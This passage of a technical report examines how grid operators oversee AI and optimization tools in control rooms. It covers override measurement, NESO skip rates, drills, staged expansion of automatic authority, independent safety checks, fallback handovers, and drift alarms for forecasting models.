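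The most useful result for designing an override comes from one emergency with ACAT. The operator found a complete solution in the study software, but left out one step on the simulated live grid because he was confident that fewer actions would be enough. The grid stayed outside its limits. He still gave his own performance full marks, as he did in every emergency. Software should therefore run the security check on the action an operator is about to take, even if a similar plan has just passed. A company also can't rely on operators' own ratings to tell whether they intervened well.

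In the hard emergency, the contingency analysis software failed to find a solution, so he had only the manual in one run and the manual plus ACAT in the other. Both runs ended with the grid almost or entirely within its limits. The researchers call the results roughly the same, but on the simulated live grid the penalty for changes was 55% higher with ACAT. He also trusted ACAT much less than the manual, although a tool that still gives answers when the usual analysis fails could be very valuable.

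The experiment shows why someone may reject a poor prototype after a few days. It can't show automation bias, because the participant never had a long run of good advice. He said he had seen too little of ACAT to judge its reliability. A better test would give several shift operators a good tool for several months and then introduce a few errors.

### What Nordic operators say

*Operator perspectives and attitudes to evolving tasks and tools* (Svensson, Borell and Osvalder, 2026) reports a survey of grid operators in the Nordic countries that received 15 responses. The respondents said that the more volatile grid needs more active balancing, and they regarded automation as essential. They also worried about reliability, stress and the skills they would need. Some were hesitant because they had worked with too many tools at once and with outdated systems.

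Fifteen respondents are too few to estimate how common these views are, and a questionnaire measures attitudes, not what people do when a tool is wrong. Still, the answers make it hard to attribute distrust to a dislike of automation. Operators can want automation and still doubt a particular tool, and a company gives them good reason for doubt when it brings in a new tool without removing an old one. Svensson's thesis also used a questionnaire, and the two studies may share some respondents.

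### Why the acceptance rate misleads

Companies will be tempted to report how often operators accept a tool's advice, because software can count this automatically. In a hypothetical trial, a tool makes 200 recommendations, of which 180 are right and 20 are wrong. The operator responds as follows:

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 171 | 14 | 185 |
| Rejected | 9 | 6 | 15 |
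| **Total** | 180 | 20 | 200 |

The operator accepted 185 of the 200 recommendations (92.5%) but caught only 6 of the 20 errors (30%). Nine of the 15 rejections were of correct recommendations. The acceptance rate alone would make the tool look good and the operator look careful.

A second operator accepts all 180 correct recommendations and five of the 20 wrong ones. The acceptance rate is again 92.5%, but this operator catches 75% of the errors. A third operator approves everything unread, and so has an acceptance rate of 100% but catches no errors.

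Companies should instead report the share of wrong recommendations that operators caught and the share of right ones they rejected. This requires simulating every recommendation afterwards, including the rejected ones, on the grid as it was at the time to decide which were wrong. Companies also need rules for classifying recommendations that were safe but wasteful and those that operators edited before accepting. They should also weight errors by severity, because the 14 that operators missed could all be needless switching operations or could include one that would have blacked out a city.

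Even the right measure, the share of the tool's errors that operators catch, needs a lot of data. If an operator catches 6 of 20 errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be anything from 12% to 54%. Estimating it to within about ten percentage points takes around 100 errors. A tool good enough for a control room may take years to make that many, so most of the evidence has to come from errors that trainers plant in a simulator.

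### Skip rates, a public measure of departures from the cheapest order

Great Britain publishes a skip rate, which is a little like an override rate. In the Balancing Mechanism, the market NESO uses to keep supply and demand equal close to real time, power stations and batteries submit prices for supplying more (offers) or less (bids). A skip happens when the control room accepts a more expensive unit although a cheaper one was available.

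NESO's *Skip Rate Methodology & Implementation guide* (2024) sets out the calculation, which treats each five-minute period separately, and bids separately from offers. For offers it works like this:

1. Add up the energy that the control room accepted.
2. List every unit that could have supplied energy, cheapest first.
3. Go down the list until the units would have supplied the same total. This is the energy "in merit".
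4. Count as skipped any energy in merit that the control room did not accept, and divide it by the total.

Suppose the control room needs 100 MWh. Unit A offers 60 MWh at £50/MWh, unit B offers 60 MWh at £70/MWh, and unit C offers 100 MWh at £90/MWh. The cheapest choice is 60 MWh from A and 40 MWh from B. If the control room takes the 40 MWh from C instead, the skip rate is 40% and the extra cost is £800. If C had charged £71/MWh, the skip rate would still be 40%, but the extra cost would be only £40. The skip rate therefore measures how much energy was taken out of price order but does not measure the extra cost.

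The list in step 2 should contain only units that operators could have used, so NESO removes the others in five stages. It removes offers from wind farms, units on the wrong side of a line that is at capacity, and units that need more than about half an hour's notice. It also removes actions that would reverse an earlier instruction, and pumped-storage plants that would have to switch directly between pumping and generating.

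The choice of denominator matters even more. One version divides the skipped energy by all the energy accepted in the market. The other counts only actions that balance supply and demand, not those taken to protect the network. In a presentation comparing the two, NESO put the first at roughly 10% and the second at roughly 50%.

The energy-balancing skip rate, the version NESO now reports each month, fell from 43% in January 2025 to 32% in December, according to *Positive progress on skip rates and next steps* by Dyke (2026), NESO's director of system operations. Dyke's February letter, *Skip Rate Reduction Target* (2026), set a target average of 30% for January to June 2026. The actual average was 31%, but the monthly rate rose to 39% in July. *Lower skip rates for UK battery storage but NESO plans further reform* (ESS News, 2026) reported that the battery skip rate fell from 49% in the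 first half of 2025 to 38% in the first half of 2026. In July, however, the battery rate was about 44%, the same as a year earlier.

A skip can be the right decision. Suppose a battery has 40 MWh left at 17:00 and offers it cheaply, but the control room expects a shortage at 18:00. Saving that energy and paying more for a gas plant at 17:00 may be safer and cheaper over the evening. The calculation counts this as a skip because it treats each five-minute period separately and ignores how much charge a battery has left. It also leaves out limits on how fast a plant can change its output. NESO gave a similar reason for part of July's increase, saying operators had sometimes committed slower plants early and kept batteries for later.

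A planned extension of the skip rate could also be unfair to operators. NESO is preparing to report skips among units used to relieve full lines, and its new method is based on the assumption that every unit is equally effective. But its control room takes differences in effectiveness into account. Suppose one plant costs £90 per MWh and all its output relieves the line, while another costs £60 per MWh but only half its output does. Relieving the line by 100 MW for an hour costs £9,000 with the first plant and £12,000 with the second. An operator who correctly chose the first would add to the skip rate.

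NESO's *Skip Rate RCA Outcomes*, which reports an investigation of 25 possible causes, rated individual operators' decisions as a weak influence on the skip rate, though it called the analysis clearly limited. Reserve services, frequency response and the division of units into zones had strong effects. The software's dispatch advice had a moderate effect, so operators may cause skips by following advice as well as by departing from it. Before changes planned for October 2024, operators had no advice on how much to take from batteries as a group and had to estimate it by hand.

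Skip rates therefore can't serve as an override rate. They compare dispatch with a price list drawn up afterwards, whereas an override departs from what a tool recommended at the time. A company designing its own measure can still learn from NESO, which published its method and its reasons for excluding units, and keeps investigating what causes skips. The 30% target also allowed for some skips, since zero would be the wrong goal. A target for fewer overrides would be riskier than one for fewer skips, because operators could meet it by approving recommendations they hadn't checked.

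### Practising without the tool, and with a wrong one

Operators need drills in which the tool is unavailable, so that they practise working from the fallback, and drills in which it gives wrong output, so that they practise noticing errors. An unavailable tool is easier to deal with because everyone can see that it is missing, whereas wrong output looks the same as correct output.

Trainers can plant several kinds of error: a plan based on an old forecast, a plan that relieves one line but overloads another, or a sensible plan for the wrong substation. Most recommendations in the drill should be right, and some of the right ones should be unfamiliar, to test whether operators reject good advice because it looks strange. If half the recommendations are wrong, operators will quickly learn to suspect everything, and the results will be a poor guide to an ordinary shift. Planting four errors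 among 40 recommendations for each of 25 operators would give 100 errors. The estimate would be somewhat less precise than one from 100 separate operators, because one person's mistakes tend to be alike.

Drills can also help operators learn when to trust the tool. The engineer in the American experiment didn't know when ACAT was reliable, and a day's training wasn't enough to teach him. Operators should see the tool's record broken down by condition, for example that it has done well with one line out of service but poorly in storms. They can then spend their limited checking time on the conditions where it is most likely to be wrong.

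Simulators can't fully reproduce a real shift, so operators should also run the grid without the tool from time to time. Svensson recommends recurrent training to maintain the ability to operate manually. Planned maintenance is a convenient time to practise. On 7 July 2026 NESO took key parts of its scheduling and dispatch system out of service for 206 minutes, after checking with the control room in advance and again on the day. A company could schedule similar outages for its AI tool, starting on quiet days and keeping the tool ready to return if conditions worsen.

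Manual shifts presumably cost the company money that the tool would save. The company can limit this cost by basing the frequency of manual shifts on how operators perform in drills without the tool. If their times and error rates hold steady from one drill to the next, the operators are getting enough practice. If the results get worse, the company should schedule more manual shifts or give the tool less of the work.

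Operators should also record why they overrode a recommendation. A short list of reasons is quicker than free text:

- the data was wrong or old
- the plan failed a security check
- it broke an operating rule
- the operator knew something the tool did not
- there was a better option
- there was no time to check

The last reason deserves particular attention because it means the tool requires decisions faster than people can make them. Operators should be able to act first and record the reason afterwards, since having to fill in a form first would make accepting easier than rejecting. The log should also cover acceptances, including how long the recommendation was open and whether the operator ran a check. If operators approve complicated plans within four seconds, they probably aren't reading them.

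Operators will give honest reasons only if the log isn't used to punish them. NESO anonymised operators when it studied their influence on skips, and other companies could do the same for routine analysis. They would still need to keep names, under restricted access, to investigate serious incidents.

### When seconds matter

People who favour automatic control argue, with good reason, that human approval adds delay, and sometimes error, in an emergency. In the Iberian blackout, operators had only seconds to react. The engineer in the American experiment usually needed several minutes to deal with an emergency. His slowest run took just over 15 minutes, longer than the operations manual allowed for correcting dangerously low voltage. Operators also make mistakes. In 2006, E.ON Netz's operators coupled a busbar without simulating the result.

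Approval is also impractical when there are too many decisions for a person to weigh each one. Dyke counts over 200,000 balancing actions in June 2026, or one every 13 seconds on average. In NESO's newer dispatch software, operators can work with a target for a whole group of units, and the software then divides the target among them and sends the instructions in bulk. Operators use their judgement to decide on the target, which they have time to do.

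For slower problems, whether approval is worthwhile depends on what it catches and what it costs. In the hypothetical trial, the operator stopped six errors, wrongly rejected nine good recommendations and delayed all 200. If *H* is the average harm from an error, *C* the cost of a wrongful rejection and *D* the cost of each delay, approval pays when:

6*H* > 9*C* + 200*D*

If a wrongful rejection costs £10,000 and each delay costs £1,000, requiring approval is worthwhile when the average error would do more than about £48,000 of harm. A switching mistake that cuts off a town would easily exceed that, but a slightly wasteful reserve figure might not. Catching more errors lowers the threshold. With the same delays, it would be about £13,000 for an operator who caught 15 errors and rejected no good advice.

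Companies can also make operator approval faster without removing it. If operators have a shortlist of familiar switching plans, as TenneT's do, they only need to decide on the day whether a plan fits. Software can run the security check before it shows a recommendation, so that operators don't have to wait for the result.

None of this helps in an event that is over in 30 seconds. People can intervene only before such an event, by deciding what an automatic system may do, and after it, by stopping the system from doing more.

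## Moving from advice to automatic action

When software acts without approval, the system operator has to replace human review of each action before it reaches the grid with limits, automatic checks and a gradual extension of the tool's authority. Little public evidence shows how to do this with machine-learning tools, and the best-known example, in China, may never have controlled any grid equipment. Conventional software offers better precedents.

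### Which decisions justify automatic action

The most common argument for automatic action is speed. In *Grid Mind*, a presentation on a learned voltage controller, Shi and Wang (2019) point out that operators take seconds to minutes to decide. They aim for software that acts in under a second. Grids already have devices that act automatically in emergencies, such as relays that disconnect some customers if the frequency falls too far. These relays follow a simple threshold, which engineers can test far more thoroughly than a neural network.

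The company should time the whole sequence, from the change on the grid to the movement of the equipment, not just the calculation. A controller that receives new data every five minutes can't respond to an event that lasts 30 seconds, even if it needs only a millisecond to choose an action.

Volume is often a good reason to use a learned tool, since operators can't weigh thousands of small actions one by one. But the same mistake can affect all of those actions. If a faulty forecast causes a tool to request 5 MW too much from each of 200 batteries, the total error is 1,000 MW. The tool therefore needs a limit on the combined effect of its instructions as well as on each one.

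The third consideration is whether the effects can be reversed. An operator can usually return a generator's voltage setting to its old value within minutes. Reclosing an open busbar coupler is less certain, because the voltages on its two sides may drift too far apart for it to close safely. A power station that has shut down may need hours to restart. If customers are disconnected by mistake, reconnecting them does not undo the harm caused by the outage.

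By these tests, small voltage adjustments are a good candidate for automatic mode. A daily reserve recommendation is a poor one, since it is a single figure that people have hours to check. The coupler tool should probably stay advisory at first, because people usually have time to check its recommendation when a line is at 96% of its limit, and a bad switching action can be hard to undo.

As a compromise between the two modes, operators can approve an action in advance for a few hours, under stated conditions, and leave the timing to the software. They might, for instance, let the tool open one coupler that afternoon if the line exceeds 98% and the security check still passes. This works well when a person can judge the action beforehand but couldn't respond quickly enough at the time.

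### Widening authority one change at a time

Suppose a company has a learned tool for adjusting generators' voltage settings every five minutes, and the tool has done well in advisory mode. The company could widen the tool's authority as follows. The figures are illustrative, and percentages are of nominal voltage.

| Step | Area | Hours | Largest change per run | Supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
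| 1 | One region | Two hours on one day | 0.25% | An engineer and an extra operator watch every change |
| 2 | One region | Weekdays, 9:00 to 17:00 | 0.25% | As in step 1 |
| 3 | One region | Weekdays, 9:00 to 17:00 | 0.25% | Normal shift, with an engineer on call |
| 4 | One region | Weekdays, 9:00 to 17:00 | 0.5% | As in step 3 |
| 5 | One region | All hours within the tested range | 0.5% | As in step 3 |
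| 6 | Two regions | All hours within the tested range | 0.5% | As in step 3 |

After the first test, each step changes only one column, so if problems appear at step 4, the larger adjustments are the likely cause. If a company added a region, extended the hours and withdrew the engineer in the same week, the cause would be much harder to find.

The first test mainly checks whether instructions reach the right generator, whether the generator responds as expected and whether the off switch works. Engineers should use the switch during the test, while extra staff are there. Two hours contain only 24 runs, so even if the runs were independent, a test with no failures would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 12%.

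Later steps should require a minimum number of actions as well as hours. A tool that makes no changes for a month has a clean record but has provided almost no evidence of how well it controls the grid. The company should also consider which periods are easy for the tool. Voltage often rises when demand is low, because lightly loaded lines produce reactive power, so a quiet night for the staff can be difficult for a voltage tool.

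The first region needs a boundary for measurement as well as for control. In one of Shi and Wang's simulations, on a 200-node grid, the controller adjusted five neighbouring generators, and its calculations covered 30 nodes around them. This is a sensible size for a first step, but the adjustments can also affect voltages outside the area, so engineers should check the whole grid.

The plan should set out when the tool's authority will be reduced. A breach of a limit might stop the tool completely, while three late runs in a day might return it to the previous step. Before returning to the higher step, the tool should meet that step's criteria again, since its earlier success doesn't show that the repaired version works.

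### Checks between the tool and the grid

The tool should send a request to a separate program, which allows or blocks the action. This program needs its own access to measurements and its own copy of the limits. For the coupler tool, it would run the N-1 check with the coupler open. If the calculation finds no solution, the program should block the action, because the check hasn't shown that it is safe.

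A check that uses the tool's own network model will repeat the model's mistakes. Companies can't always afford two complete models, but they can compare the check's predictions with direct measurements. Suppose the check predicts that opening the coupler will reduce the line's loading from 96% to 85%, and the measured loading afterwards is 92%. The line is within its limit, but something in the model is probably wrong, so the software should stop making changes until an engineer has investigated the discrepancy.

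Rate limits restrict how far and how often the tool can change something. They give people time to notice a mistake, but they also change the problem the tool has to solve. In an example from Diao and colleagues, the controller corrected the voltages of a small grid in two actions. From the first action to the second, it raised one generator's setting from 97.5% to 105% of nominal voltage. Under a limit of 0.5% every five minutes, that change would take 75 minutes, during which the grid would pass through combinations of settings that the controller hadn't selected.

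Engineers should therefore include the rate limit in training and in the backtest. Shi and Wang tried a version of their controller that changes each setting one small step at a time, and report that it learned to correct voltages in the minimum number of steps. A company would still have to check that this is fast enough, because a slow controller can't replace fast conventional equipment when voltage is rising rapidly.

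Switching needs a different kind of limit, because a coupler can't open by half a percent. A tool that opens the coupler at 95% loading and closes it again below 90% may get stuck in a loop:

- With the coupler closed, the line is at 96%, so the tool opens it.
- The loading falls to 85%, so the tool closes it.
- The loading returns to 96%.

The tool should instead close the coupler only when it predicts that the line would stay below, say, 90% with the coupler closed. A minimum time between operations and a daily maximum would limit wear if the prediction is wrong. If two automatic tools can control the same equipment, the software should let only one of them control it at a time.

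The next protection stops the tool from acting on stale data. The tool sends a regular message, called a heartbeat, to show that it is still running, and a timer in the control system withdraws the tool's authority to act if the heartbeat stops. But a healthy program can keep sending heartbeats while it reads a frozen measurement. The timer should therefore also check when the original sensor took the reading, since a program that copies the data may put a new timestamp on an old reading. A measurement that normally varies a little but has been identical for ten minutes should also trigger a check.

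When the tool stops, the fallback has to take over without a sudden change in settings. Engineers call this a bumpless transfer. If the tool has set a generator to 103% of nominal voltage and the fallback's timetable calls for 100%, the fallback should start at 103% and move gradually towards 100%, checking the grid's limits along the way.

Many conventional controllers need an extra step because they keep a memory of past errors. A common type calculates its output as:

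*u* = *Ke* + *I*

Here *e* is the present error, *K* is a fixed multiplier and *I* is the accumulated correction. If the tool's last setting was *u*₀, the software should set *I* to *u*₀ − *Ke* at transfer, so that the fallback's first output is also *u*₀. Without this step, *I* could still hold a value from hours earlier and make the setting jump.

For a coupler, the equivalent is to leave it in its present position, because returning it to the normal position could overload the line. The fallback should first calculate whether the present layout is secure and, if it is not, refer the decision to the operator or follow a tested procedure.

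### The voltage controller in Jiangsu

State Grid, China's largest grid company, tried a learned voltage controller in a real control centre in Jiangsu, a province on the country's east coast. The project came from GEIRI North America, a research institute in California, and State Grid sponsored its early work. In their 2019 paper, Diao and colleagues thank two employees of State Grid's Jiangsu company for their ideas.

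The controller described in that paper receives the voltages at the grid's nodes and the power flows on its lines and transformers, then chooses a voltage setting for each generator. The 14-node test grid had five generators with five possible settings each, which makes 3,125 combinations. According to Shi and Wang, one version of the controller could choose from only 120 combinations because it had to give each generator a different setting. This restriction made learning easier, but it wasn't a safety limit, and it ruled out simple actions such as setting every generator to 100%.

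The controller learned in a power-flow simulator with random loads. It chose settings at random at first, then relied more on actions that had scored well as it learned. In one test with line failures, after several hundred attempts, it could correct the voltages in most cases in fewer than two actions. The failed lines came from a list of only four, on a grid with 20 lines and transformers.

Diao and colleagues left random exploration on during the final test, at a rate of one decision in 1,000. Around case 4,100, the controller made a random move and needed several more actions to correct the voltages. This is harmless in a simulator, but at that rate a controller that makes a decision every five minutes would act at random about every three and a half days. A company should switch off random exploration before connecting such a controller to the grid. If the controller continues to learn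 from live data, engineers should train a copy and validate it before it replaces the running version.

The group described its control-centre prototype in a later paper, *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation and Control* (2020). The prototype exchanged data with Jiangsu's energy management system every five minutes. It used a newer algorithm, soft actor-critic, trained in a simulator and periodically retrained on recent data. Its second goal was to reduce the energy lost in the lines without overloading any of them.

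In tests on real snapshots of the grid, the controller corrected most voltage problems and reduced losses by an average of about 3.6%. That percentage is a share of the losses, so a grid that loses 2% of its electricity in the lines would save about 0.07% of the total.

The published evidence doesn't show that the controller ran the grid, even though it was described as "deployed in the control center". In the 2019 design, the software suggests an action and its expected result, and a person verifies both before anyone carries out the action. Shi and Wang's diagram has the same step. They saw the tool as an assistant in the medium term and as the core of an automatic system only in the long term. The reported results from Jiangsu come from numerical studies on snapshots, so they are estimates of what the actions would have done.

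The prototype probably ran on live data and produced suggestions, in shadow or advisory mode. The papers do not report how many suggestions operators carried out, or any grid measurements from before and after those actions. It is unclear whether the controller is still running or has since received more authority. The Jiangsu prototype is good evidence that a learned controller can connect to a real control centre and produce answers in time, but not that it can safely act by itself.

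### How Texas replaced its dispatch software

ERCOT's change of dispatch software on 5 December 2025 is a better example of a handover, although neither the old program nor the new one uses machine learning. Both solve an optimization problem every five minutes and send instructions to power stations. The old program dispatched energy, while ERCOT mostly decided a day ahead which plants would provide reserve. The new one, called Real-Time Co-optimization plus Batteries, chooses energy and reserve together in each run. It also models a battery as one device with a limited charge, whereas the old program modeled it as a generator and a separate load.

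ERCOT began trials with market companies in May 2025. The companies first practised sending offers and data in the new format. Later the new program ran in shadow mode across the whole market, calculating dispatch from live information while the old program continued to control the power stations.

In the autumn, ERCOT moved on to closed-loop tests, in which the new program's instructions controlled the real grid for short, scheduled periods before the old program took over again. These tests could reveal problems that shadow mode can't, such as a power station that responds wrongly to a correct instruction. They could also show how the new instructions interacted with the faster control that adjusts plants every few seconds between dispatch runs.

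Returning to the old program was as useful as the test itself, because it let ERCOT practise the handover in both directions before it needed either one. An AI project could do the same by announcing a short test, bringing in extra staff, letting the tool control the equipment, and then returning to the fallback while everything is still working.

But the Texas case is only partly comparable to introducing a learned tool. Dispatch there was already automatic, so operators didn't have to get used to actions being taken without their approval. An optimization program also states its limits as equations, and engineers can look up which limit determined a result. A neural network may stay within a limit in every test without containing any rule that enforces it, so it needs the separate check described above.

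A fallback can also become unusable after the change, because the old program may not be able to read companies' offers once they arrive in a new format. A system operator should decide how long to keep the old method usable and who will maintain it. A fallback is easier to keep when the AI tool only adjusts existing settings, because the old method can keep receiving the same data indefinitely.

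Britain is preparing a similar handover for the software that monitors and controls its network. NESO's *Cost Monitoring Framework (CMF) Summary* (2026) describes progress on a "Shadow Control Room", where staff can test the new system realistically and comment on it before the changeover. The summary reports that the project is ready for the changeover and treats the old system's removal as completed "for reporting purposes". A month later, NESO's *Digitalisation Strategy & Action Plan* (2026) still listed both as milestones for the two financial years from April 2026. Anyone using progress reports as evidence should check whether "completed" means that the new system is in control.

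### Automatic fault isolation on local networks

Local distribution networks have used automatic switching for years. Their circuits, called feeders, often have remote-controlled switches that divide them into sections, plus normally open switches that can connect them to neighbouring feeders. When a tree falls on a line, software uses sensor readings to locate the damaged section. It opens the switches on both sides, then reconnects the undamaged sections to the original feeder or to a neighbouring one with enough capacity. Engineers call this fault location, isolation and service restoration, or FLISR.

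In manual mode, the software proposes the switching and an operator validates it before operating the switches remotely. In automatic mode, the software carries out all these steps itself. Both modes use the same equipment, so a utility can begin in manual mode, compare the proposals with what its operators would have done, and then move to automatic mode one feeder at a time.

The US Department of Energy studied five utilities in a 2014 report, *Fault Location, Isolation, and Service Restoration Technologies Reduce Outage Impact and Duration*. During an outage, the technology reduced the number of customers interrupted by up to 45% and the total minutes of interruption by up to 51%. Fully automatic switching generally brought larger improvements than switching that operators validated. This wasn't a controlled experiment, since utilities and feeders differ, and the reductions depend on an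 estimate of what would have happened without the switches.

In a hypothetical outage, a fault cuts power to a feeder with 1,500 customers. The 500 on the damaged section wait 90 minutes for a repair in either mode. The other 1,000 get their power back after 12 minutes in manual mode or one minute in automatic mode. US utilities commonly count only interruptions longer than five minutes as sustained, so in automatic mode these 1,000 customers would usually be left out of that count.

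| | Customers with a sustained interruption | Total customer minutes |
|---|---|---|
| No remote switching | 1,500 | 135,000 |
| Manual mode | 1,500 | 57,000 |
| Automatic mode | 500 | 46,000 |

Most of the saving in minutes comes from remote switching. Removing the operator's approval saves only another 11,000 minutes, but it reduces the official number of interrupted customers by two thirds. The case for automation can therefore look strong or weak depending on which figure a company reports. Much of the benefit of a transmission tool may likewise come from better data or faster switching that operators could use themselves.

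Fault isolation suits automatic mode because the customers have already lost their supply, the possible actions are few, and the effect is local. However, if the software locates the fault in the wrong section, it may reconnect the damaged line. Utilities also have to block automatic switching where crews are working, because restoring power there could kill someone. A recommendation tool for the transmission grid needs the same kind of block, and operators must be able to apply it without confirmation from the tool.

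The record of these systems supports automating narrow tasks with clear boundaries. It provides much less evidence about a learned tool that can rearrange a transmission grid, where one bad action could affect millions of people who still have power.

### Britain's Volta programme in 2026

Volta is NESO's programme to bring machine learning and new optimization software into the British control room. The April 2026 presentation *System Security in the Era of Renewables and Balancing* (Woodhouse, 2026) describes it as a vision under development. Woodhouse is at AFRY, a consultancy that works on the programme. The design combines forecasting models that adapt to new data, a range of possible future conditions, and optimizers that plan dispatch over several time periods. It also includes displays for operators and monitoring of the optimizer's performance over time.

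Two smaller tools are closer to use than the complete system. One is a scheduling adviser that NESO is developing with the company Faculty AI. Staff now schedule power stations from a day ahead to four hours ahead through a largely manual, 47-step process, according to NESO's *Volta* registration document. The project was to find out whether AI could recommend schedules and test scenarios. It had a budget of £1 million and was due to end in February 2026, according to NESO's *Volta* project page.

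The other tool predicts demand in real time. NESO's *Volta* page for this project gives a budget of £1.6 million and an expected saving of about £43 million if the tool reduces the average error by 50 MW. The saving seems to be 50 MW multiplied by the hours in a year and by £100 per megawatt-hour. That assumes every megawatt-hour of avoided error saves £100, although some errors cancel out or cost little to correct. A shadow run could measure the reduction in error, but the saving would need a separate calculation based on actual balancing decisions.

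NESO's 2025 roadmap scheduled both tools to run in shadow mode in the control room during 2026. The May 2026 spending summary reports progress on real-time prediction and connections to other operational systems. But the June plan still lists integrating Volta's predictor, along with the scheduling adviser, as a milestone for the period to March 2028. Neither the May summary nor the June plan gives results from a shadow run or describes a Volta tool that sends instructions to power stations.

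The largest part of the programme, the Grand Optimiser, is at an earlier stage. *UK’s NESO partners with Alphabet’s Tapestry on Grand Optimiser project* (Latief, 2025) reported in September 2025 that NESO is working on it with Tapestry, a project at Alphabet's innovation lab. NESO's *The Volta programme* lists what the project will deliver: a design for how several optimizers would work together, a plan for connecting them to existing systems, a development roadmap and a mock-up of the display. These are useful preparation for building the software, but none is a working system that can dispatch power stations. NESO's June plan lists the Grand Optimiser itself as another milestone for the period to March 2028.

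| Part | Position in mid-2026 |
|---|---|
| Real-time predictor | In development, with integration planned |
| Scheduling adviser | Research project due to have ended, with operational version planned |
| Grand Optimiser | Design work, with software planned |
| Automatic dispatch by Volta | No published evidence of use |

The control room already has some automation in its newer dispatch software, the Open Balancing Platform, which is in use and separate from Volta. NESO is still moving balancing functions onto it from older programs, so a Volta tool would have to connect to a control room that is changing. To manage this, NESO has produced a joint roadmap of changes to its scheduling and dispatch tools through 2028, covering the dependencies between Volta, the balancing software and the new network control system.

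With so many changes at once, engineers could easily credit a new tool with an improvement that came from something else. If skip rates fall in the month when the scheduling adviser and a new dispatch function are both introduced, nobody will know which one helped. NESO could avoid this by introducing them at different times, or by continuing to run the old method in the background and scoring the old and new methods on the same days.

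NESO's long-term plans anticipate more automation. The June plan includes governance for a "Safe Path to Automation" among its intended outcomes by 2031. It also includes early plans to make the choice of network layouts more automated, beginning with a review of practice elsewhere and a set of requirements. These goals do not specify which decisions software would carry out and which would still need approval.

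### What the live trial environment is for

NESO's Live Trial Environment is for testing new services and equipment from companies that help balance supply and demand, not for giving an AI tool brief control of the British grid. It belongs to a separate programme, REVEAL, and NESO defined it as a dedicated, configurable environment for running live trials.

The proof of concept tested communication. NESO's *REVEAL Project* asked for a company that could connect its control point and trading system to the platform. The company would send test data, receive an example dispatch instruction that it was not meant to carry out, and connect a meter to show that live readings could reach the platform. A successful test shows that messages arrive in the right form, but not how a power station or the grid would respond.

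NESO's *Innovation Annual Summary 2024/25* (2025) says in its foreword that REVEAL has delivered the Live Trial Environment, but its detailed account describes less progress. The team had copied the control room's data exchanges in a proof of concept and still had to move it onto NESO's own computer systems. Only then would the team build a basic version with "genuine trialling capabilities".

The June 2026 plan describes a Digital Trials Platform that has a very similar purpose to REVEAL's environment and is probably its successor. It would run in the cloud, outside the critical systems that control the grid, so companies could test ideas without operational risk. The planned trials include groups of heat pumps, batteries with limited charge and instructions for less than one megawatt.

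This separation makes the platform a good place to find faulty messages and awkward procedures. NESO could also use it to test whether thousands of small devices respond to an instruction as their owners expect. But a Volta tool that passed every trial there would still have no record of controlling the real grid, so it would need short, supervised tests in the control room, with the existing dispatch software ready to take over.

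## Watching the tool after deployment and withdrawing it if needed

A tool that passed its tests can still become less accurate as the grid changes. Engineers call this loss of accuracy "drift". Solar panels on local networks reduce demand on the transmission grid, so a British demand forecast depends heavily on the sun. Solar output reached a record 12.7 GW on 18 March 2025, according to NESO's *End-Scheme Incentives Report Annex A* (2025). In July 2026 NESO reported a peak of 15.8 GW. A model trained only on the earlier data would have been operating outside its tested range, even though nobody had changed it.

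### What to monitor

Engineers get the earliest warning from the tool's inputs, which they can check before anyone knows the outcome. Each week, they can count the hours when inputs fell outside the tested range and compare inputs from the remaining hours with the validation data. National Grid ESO's *Probabilistic Machine Learning Solution for Dynamic Reserve Setting* (2023) lists code for detecting drift in the reserve model's inputs and in the errors it predicts.

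Engineers should also track errors by type of condition, though the most obvious condition may not be the one that explains the errors. In March 2026 the British demand forecast was wrong by 985 MW on average, mainly because of solar. NESO's *Incentives BP3 End-Scheme Report Reported Metrics Annex* (2026) found that changing or complicated cloud made the errors worse, and that they did not follow the amount of solar output. Solar output peaked at 10.8 GW on 28 March, 4.1 GW on the 29th and 9.5 GW on the 30th. The 29th was cloudy and had an average error of 2,094 MW, which an alarm for high solar output would have missed.

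The team has to decide which measurements count as the actual outcome. The analysis site Watt-Logic checked Britain's demand forecasts from November 2024 to December 2025 against two published versions of actual demand. The average error was almost the same with both (675 MW and 679 MW), but the largest error was 4,931 MW with one version and 5,712 MW with the other.

Overrides can reveal a problem before the error figures do, since operators may notice odd recommendations within days. But a falling override rate may mean only that operators have stopped checking.

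The system operator should count failed and late runs separately and record their causes. In July 2026, IT problems led NESO to miss or delay one demand forecast and four wind forecasts. Software can do much of this counting. A new demand predictor in the British control room calculates its own accuracy live, according to NESO's *Incentives BP3 End-Scheme Report Evidence Chapters* (2026). Someone should check such figures against separate measurements, because a faulty data feed could corrupt both the forecast and its accuracy score.

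A near miss is a failure that did no harm because something else stopped it. If an operator accepts the coupler tool's advice and the security check then blocks it, the grid is fine but the tool has failed. Ofgem's questions about the heatwave of June 2026, when no customer lost supply, are a good template. In Ofgem's *Review and investigation of energy system operation during extreme heat*, the regulator asks NESO to establish what happened, what the control room decided and why, and whether anyone broke a rule. It also asks whether the control room's records are good enough to answer those questions. (A separate independent review found no evidence that NESO told staff to suppress records, according to EconoTimes' *Britain’s Grid Inquiry Finds No Evidence Staff Were Told to Hide Records* (2026). Ofgem was still examining the workplace culture.)

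### Setting a drift alarm

Suppose a forecast's average error in a normal week is 600 MW, with a standard deviation of 80 MW from week to week, and a change in the grid raises the average to 680 MW. The simplest alarm sounds when one week's error passes a threshold. An alternative, called CUSUM, keeps a running total of each week's deviation from the normal average.

| Alarm sounds when | False alarms | Average time to detect the rise |
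|---|---|---|
| One week's error exceeds 680 MW | One every 6 weeks | 2 weeks |
| One week's error exceeds 760 MW | One every 44 weeks | 6 weeks |
| One week's error exceeds 840 MW | One every 14 years | 44 weeks |
| The running total exceeds 320 MW | One every 6 years or so | 8 weeks |

Each week, engineers subtract 640 MW, which is halfway between the normal and the higher average, from the error and add the result to the running total. If the total would fall below zero, they set it to zero. The total tends to shrink in normal weeks, but once the average error is 680 MW, the total grows by about 40 MW a week and reaches 320 MW in about eight weeks. A small excess adds up if it persists, while random ups and downs mostly cancel.

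These figures assume that weekly errors are independent and follow a bell curve. Real errors persist from week to week, which makes false alarms more common. Engineers should therefore test the alarm on past data before relying on it.

It makes sense to have two alarms. One only prompts an engineer to investigate. It can be sensitive, like the 760 MW threshold, because a false alarm takes just a few hours' work to check. The other leads to withdrawing the tool, so it should rarely be wrong, and the running total suits it better.

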